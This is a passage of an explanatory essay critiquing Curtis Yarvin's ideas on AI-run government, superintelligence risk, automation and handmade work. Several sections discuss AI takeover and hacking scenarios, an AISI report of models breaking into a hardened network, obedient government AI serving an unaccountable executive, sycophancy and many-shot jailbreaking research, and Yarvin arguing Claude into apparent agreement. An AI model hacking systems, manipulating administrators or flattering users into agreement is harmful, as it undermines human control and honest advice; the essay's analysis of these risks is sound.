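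Copying the servers also doesn't transfer legal authority. An import license is valid because the law empowers a particular office to issue it, so a new team can't issue a valid one just by imitating the paperwork. In Britain, a government with a parliamentary majority could pass whatever law it needed, and Yarvin relies on this when he appeals to the absolute powers of Parliament. In the United States, as The Jackpot's *Big Balls Was Just the Beginning* points out, Congress has the authority to establish and fund agencies. A president who rebuilt an agency without Congress would face the same obstacle as DOGE, even with better software.

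Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Suppose an agency with 5,000 employees decides 10 million claims a year, and the new system gets 99 percent of them right. That leaves 100,000 wrong decisions. If an official needs four hours to review each one, the reviews take 400,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 250 people. After a 95 percent cut, the agency would have only 250 people left. These numbers are invented, and a lower error rate would greatly reduce the work, but the estimate leaves out appeals against correct decisions. AI could review the appeals too, although people might reasonably object to the same system making an error and judging it.

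The law professor James Grimmelmann calls bureaucracy "the crab of human governance", because unrelated animals have repeatedly evolved crab-like bodies and institutions under similar pressures repeatedly evolve into bureaucracies. To handle appeals, for example, the new team would have to record its reasons, treat like cases alike and let somebody check its work. Within a few years it might rebuild much of what it had abolished, although with AI it could probably do so with fewer people.

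No government has tried Yarvin's version. Spoken Goods's summary of an interview with Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, describes federal use of AI as still at a very early stage. Employees had only recently received tools like ChatGPT, and the gains he expected were modest, such as summarizing 40,000 public comments. This suggests that agencies adopt AI slowly, but it doesn't show what the technology can do. Yarvin could reasonably answer that slow adoption is why he wants a new team.

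### Whether an elected government could do the same

Yarvin's proposal does not require a monarch. His example is a British party that wins an election and then legislates. An elected government could use the same models to map an agency's work, run the new system alongside the old one and reduce the staff as the new system proved reliable. It would move more slowly than a Sovereign CEO, but courts, journalists and opposition members could find its mistakes before the experienced staff had left.

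The Jackpot's *What DOGE Didn't Do* suggests why this hasn't happened yet. DOGE cut staff without reducing the work the government had to do, and it seems to have built little software to automate that work. The article argues that building software in government is very hard, and that DOGE gave up instead of making it easier, even though Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress. Simplifying hiring and purchasing rules would be less dramatic than RAGE, but an elected legislature can do it, and it would make any later use of AI much easier.

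The same tools would be more dangerous in the hands of an executive that wanted to escape control. Federal employees have a duty to refuse unconstitutional orders, but obedient software would carry them out, as a robot army would. *Rapid fire governance*, a set of proposals for strengthening democracy, would require government AI to refuse such orders too, and would let Congress quickly suspend payment for the executive's computing. The second proposal relies on Congress's existing power over spending, but it would work only while the executive rented its computers from a supplier that stopped service when unpaid.

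## What Yarvin says about superintelligence, automation and chatbots

When Yarvin talks about rebuilding agencies, he treats AI as a tool that does what the new team wants. He had already argued that it could never become much more than that. *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, the Gray Mirror essay that ends with his proof of monarchism, is mostly about why superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any human, would not be dangerous. He probably wrote it between mid-2022 and mid-2023. In it he mocks a scenario about "diamondoid" bacteria that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, published in June 2022, and he calls himself "almost fifty"; he was born in 1973.

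### Why he thinks superintelligence is harmless

Yarvin thinks the smartest people alive are already close to the point where more intelligence stops helping much. He thinks an infinite intelligence would be more useful than they are but would have nothing like the magical powers he says Yudkowsky's followers imagine.

One reason is that an AI has to act on people through messages. Yarvin imagines a superintelligence that plants a line of text in a server's log to persuade the system administrator to help it take over the world. The administrator will ignore anything he finds weird, and he will trust a line in a log much less than an email from his boss. So his mind limits what even a very clever sender can get him to do.

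Yarvin's other reason is that intelligence cannot supply missing facts. Suppose nobody has ever seen the Emperor of China's nose, and somebody asks an AI how long it is. The AI could study DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives, and might guess better than any human. The emperor's doctor, with a pair of calipers, would still beat it every time. (The story comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who used it to mock people who averaged ratings of textbooks they had not read.)

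Yarvin applies this to hacking. He had previously suggested that an AI would be safe if it could only send GET requests, the messages a browser sends to request a web page. Readers pointed out real attacks that used only GET requests. He concedes that he overstated his case and that some servers must be vulnerable to such attacks, but says infinite intelligence "won't be infinitely better at finding them".

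A commenter replied with an almost perfect counterexample: Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that had gone unnoticed for years on millions of systems. An attacker who got the right line of text into a log could take over the server without any administrator reading it. The commenter also asked why anybody would assume that an AI would be limited to GET requests, and noted that humanity went thousands of years without inventing the logarithm.

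The LessWrong forum thread *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* summarizes a related argument Yarvin has made elsewhere. He argues that an AI can affect only the virtual world, while humans control the physical world that supplies its electricity, so the AI would be in the position of a slave. He adds that a person understands addition much better than a cat does, but "the superintelligence does not understand addition much better than you". Commenters replied that AI had made progress on protein folding where humans had failed, that speed alone might be enough for an AI to take over, and that humans would lose their advantage as AI became embedded in the economy.

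The last reply is especially awkward for Yarvin because humans control the physical world partly by holding the weapons, and he wants to give the weapons to robots.

### What the results of 2026 change

Yarvin wrote that above the level of a very smart human, "relatively few patterns will be left". That now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Some of the cleverest people in history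 had looked for this proof and failed to find it, although they had all the facts they needed. Addition was a misleading example because so little about it is left to understand.

Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). So the AI did not work alone, and Yarvin could fairly say that a theorem about primes gives nobody power over anything. He could not fairly say the same of hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,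 never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute says that nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the gap between the older model and the newer ones suggests that the returns to ability in hacking are still large. It doesn't matter much whether they are infinite, because an attacker only has to be better than the defence.

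Neither result bears on the argument about missing facts, because a proof needs no measurements and a model attacking a network can see at once whether an attempt worked. An AI can't work out for certain, by thought alone, how a particular general would react to a coup or what a new drug does in the human body. Somebody has to find out, and that can take years. But this limits what an AI can deduce more than what it can discover. For example, the emperor's doctor presumably writes his measurements down, and an AI that can break into the doctor's computer can read them.

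The results don't test the argument about messages either, because neither model had to persuade anybody. Another problem with that argument is that an administrator will accept every ordinary instruction from his boss, and plenty of fraudsters make a living with messages of that kind. Yarvin ridicules the idea that an AI would hack the boss's account, but that idea is harder to dismiss now. Many AI agents also work directly on computers, so nobody has to carry out their instructions.

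If AI can break into well-protected networks, that creates a new problem for Yarvin's monarchy, because its weapon locks are only as safe as the computers that issue and check their codes. His plan needs computer security to be nearly solved, and according to the commenter who raised Log4Shell, he had argued a year earlier that it basically was.

His better argument also counts against one-person rule. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek objected that central planners cannot gather all the relevant facts, because these are scattered among millions of people. As in the example of the emperor's nose, the ruler would be guessing. A Sovereign CEO can delegate, as company bosses do, but if facts matter more than brilliance, having one exceptional person at the top is less important.

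### People whose work nobody needs

Yarvin has thought for much longer about people who cannot earn a living. The problem arises in Patchwork because a realm run for profit gains nothing from residents who produce nothing. The New Republic's *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* quotes his first suggestion for such people in San Francisco, which was to "convert them into biodiesel, which can help power the Muni buses." He then said he was joking, and gave the commercial objection that nobody would want to live in a city that did this.

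He then described the goal as "a humane alternative to genocide". The best one he could find was to "virtualize" these people by keeping them in permanent solitary confinement, connected to a virtual-reality system in which they could lead full but imaginary lives. He withdrew the biodiesel suggestion but not this one. It is hard to know how seriously he meant it, because the editor of the *Unqualified Reservations* archive warns readers not to take everything in the blog literally.

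The profit motive is supposed to protect residents, but the passage also shows how automation could turn it against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man pays his realm $20,000 a year in taxes and costs it $12,000 in policing and services. The owners make $8,000 a year from him and want him to stay. If a machine takes his job and he can pay only $3,000, they lose $9,000 a year and want him to leave. The owners of other realms would make the same calculation. In a realm where machines did nearly all the work, most residents could be in his position.

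By 2013 Yarvin was writing about technology as a distraction from decline. The archive's editor recommends *Sam Altman is not a blithering idiot* (2013), named after the investor who now runs OpenAI, as the most concise introduction to Yarvin's economics. The editor's summary contrasts American cities that thrived in 1950 but are now in ruins with Palo Alto, where beautiful young people adore their new iPads. Yarvin similarly told Peter McCormack in a February 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, that if our political and financial systems worked well, they would not constantly need new technology to bail them out.

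In that interview he was no longer dismissive about AI. He compared its likely effect to that of the Industrial Revolution, though he thought progress might plateau. He said his own company no longer had engineers, only architects, who design software and leave the code to AI. He hadn't had to fire anyone, because all his engineers could work as architects, and he thought people might want much more software if it were cheaper. He didn't expect graphic designers or translators to fare as well, because their customers would just ask the AI themselves. This is compatible with his earlier essay, since an AI doesn't have to be superhuman to replace a translator.

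Yarvin compares the result to the resource curse, in which a country strikes oil and its other industries shrink because oil money makes it easier to buy goods abroad than to make them at home. Eventually a handful of people produce most of the national income, and everybody else has to get a share of it through politics because nobody will pay for their work. He thinks AI could do this to every country at once.

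The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't favour monarchy. Norway was already a democracy with a competent state when it found oil, and it has largely avoided the resource curse. Political scientists also worry that oil money lets rulers ignore people whose taxes they no longer need. A Sovereign CEO whose income came from AI and who had a robot army would need his subjects even less than the ruler of an oil state.

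### Making work on purpose

Yarvin's solution in 2026 is much kinder than virtualization. He says economic policy should really aim to match the supply of labour with demand, so that every normal, healthy person is needed. He argues that a universal basic income would not achieve this, because people who live on an allowance are "still living like a child".

Yarvin takes his model from video games. A game designer could give players everything at the click of a button, but nobody would enjoy that, so designers add monsters and make players gather materials. As machines give us similar power over the physical world, he thinks governments will have to add difficulty too. He would have them leave AI alone and ban older technology, such as machines that make shirts. Customs officers would stop machine-made imports, treating a container of Vietnamese shoes "like it was cocaine". A shirt might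 then cost $200, but millions of people could make a living from shirts, and AI would produce enough wealth elsewhere to pay for them.

McCormack suggested that an economy of handmade goods might develop on its own, because people value things that humans make. Yarvin answered that there isn't enough demand for such things. A fake Gucci bag looks the same as a real one and costs far less, so most shoppers will choose the fake even if they would all prefer to live in a country full of artisans. Because no shopper can create that country alone, Yarvin says a libertarian order can't do it. He happily calls his alternative "guild socialism", after the Victorian designer William Morris.

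Libertarians would reject the premise. *In Praise of Job Destruction*, an essay on the blog Fake Nous, argues that if a few people owned all the robots and shared nothing, everyone else would keep making things and trading with one another as they do now. Mises Wire expects superintelligence to displace more work than the power loom did, but denies that permanent mass unemployment would follow, because whoever produces something valuable earns the income to buy something else.

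These arguments are stronger than Yarvin allows, but they depend on people without robots still being able to get land, energy and materials. The robots' owners may want those too and could outbid everyone else. Welfare also complicates the arguments, because people who receive money from the state can spend it on cheap shoes made by robots instead of shoes made by their neighbours.

Economic theory partly supports Yarvin. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in every standard model, labour's share of income falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. But workers could still earn more in total. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 2 percent, their total income would more than triple. Yarvin's concern, however, is whether workers would feel needed, which is a separate question from how much they earn.

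Even if he is right that markets can't solve this, a monarch isn't necessary. India, a democracy, has by law reserved certain textiles for handlooms since 1985, and for decades it reserved hundreds of other products for small firms. Power-loom producers widely copied the reserved cloth, but fixing that takes better inspectors, which a democracy can hire. If anything, democracies are too willing to protect producers from cheap competition, because producers lobby harder than shoppers. Several hundred thousand Amish in North America limit technology voluntarily, through the rules of a church that each adult chooses whether to join. That probably wouldn't scale to a whole country, but it shows that a strong state isn't always required.

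The plan also conflicts with Patchwork. A realm that banned cheap shirts would lose its richer residents to a neighbour that allowed the shirts, and its owners would lose money. Some people might move in for the artisan life, but competition between thousands of tiny realms makes a general ban almost impossible. Yarvin now needs a large country with well-guarded ports, and in the interview he praises the governments of Oliver Cromwell and the Tudors for taking total responsibility.

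Players can also quit a game they dislike. At one point Yarvin wonders about bringing back war, under rules that forbid explosives, electricity and chemicals, because he thinks men need it. An elected government would have to persuade the men before it could do this.

### The attempt to convert Claude

The blog post *In Defense of Mencius Moldbug* reports that Yarvin published a Gray Mirror post called "Redpilling Claude" on January 13, 2026. Redpilling people means converting them to a truth that society supposedly hides. According to *In Defense*, Yarvin pressed Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to see progressive values as contingent choices instead of ethical requirements, until it appeared to agree. *In Defense* is weak evidence for the details because its author generated nearly all of it with AI.

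A chatbot's agreement after a long argument is not very surprising, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, known as its context. Once the context contains several concessions, another is a natural continuation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five leading assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because human raters sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled models' contexts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more of these exchanges the context contained, the more likely the model was to comply with such requests itself.

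Both papers studied older models, and neither examined Yarvin's conversation. Somebody could test Yarvin's conversion of Claude by arguing with fresh copies for just as long from a socialist position, then asking every copy the same questions. If Claude was persuaded of socialism as readily, its agreement with Yarvin would be weak evidence of who was right.

This is a serious problem for a ruler who wants to replace officials with AI. Kings have always had trouble finding advisers who will contradict them, and a model that gradually adopts its user's opinions would not contradict them either. The change would not spread to other users, because a conversation leaves the trained model unchanged. To change the answers everybody gets, a ruler would need to control the model's training or its standing instructions. In Yarvin's terms, that would be a far more powerful Cathedral than Harvard, and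 unlike the existing Cathedral, it would have somebody in charge.

The episode also weakens his claim that an AI can do little with messages people would accept. Over a long conversation, a series of reasonable-sounding steps may lead a listener to accept something they would have refused at the start. If Yarvin can do this to Claude, a more persuasive AI might do it to a system administrator.

### Whether he wants an AI to rule

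Yarvin does not appear to have proposed an AI as ruler, or as official adviser to one. In his designs the CEO, the shareholders and the trustees are all human, and the machines obey them. The closest he comes to describing an AI adviser in the McCormack interview is when he says his own lawyers are on their way out because he is going to take Claude to his family court case. He also says he still has to "hold Claude's hand" when programming.

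Yarvin's theory doesn't clearly rule out an AI monarch. His argument for monarchy requires a single commander, and an AI could fill that role without growing old or leaving the throne to an incompetent heir. But whoever could retrain the AI would be the real sovereign, so the trustees would have to guard the training process instead of the king's token. Yarvin has less reason than most people to want such a ruler, since he thinks intelligence beyond the best human level adds little.

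Yarvin mostly looks for character in a ruler. He told McCormack that power should feel like a burden and a duty, and that Trump doesn't want more of it because he has never felt it that way. He said Napoleon absolutely believed it was his duty to rule France.
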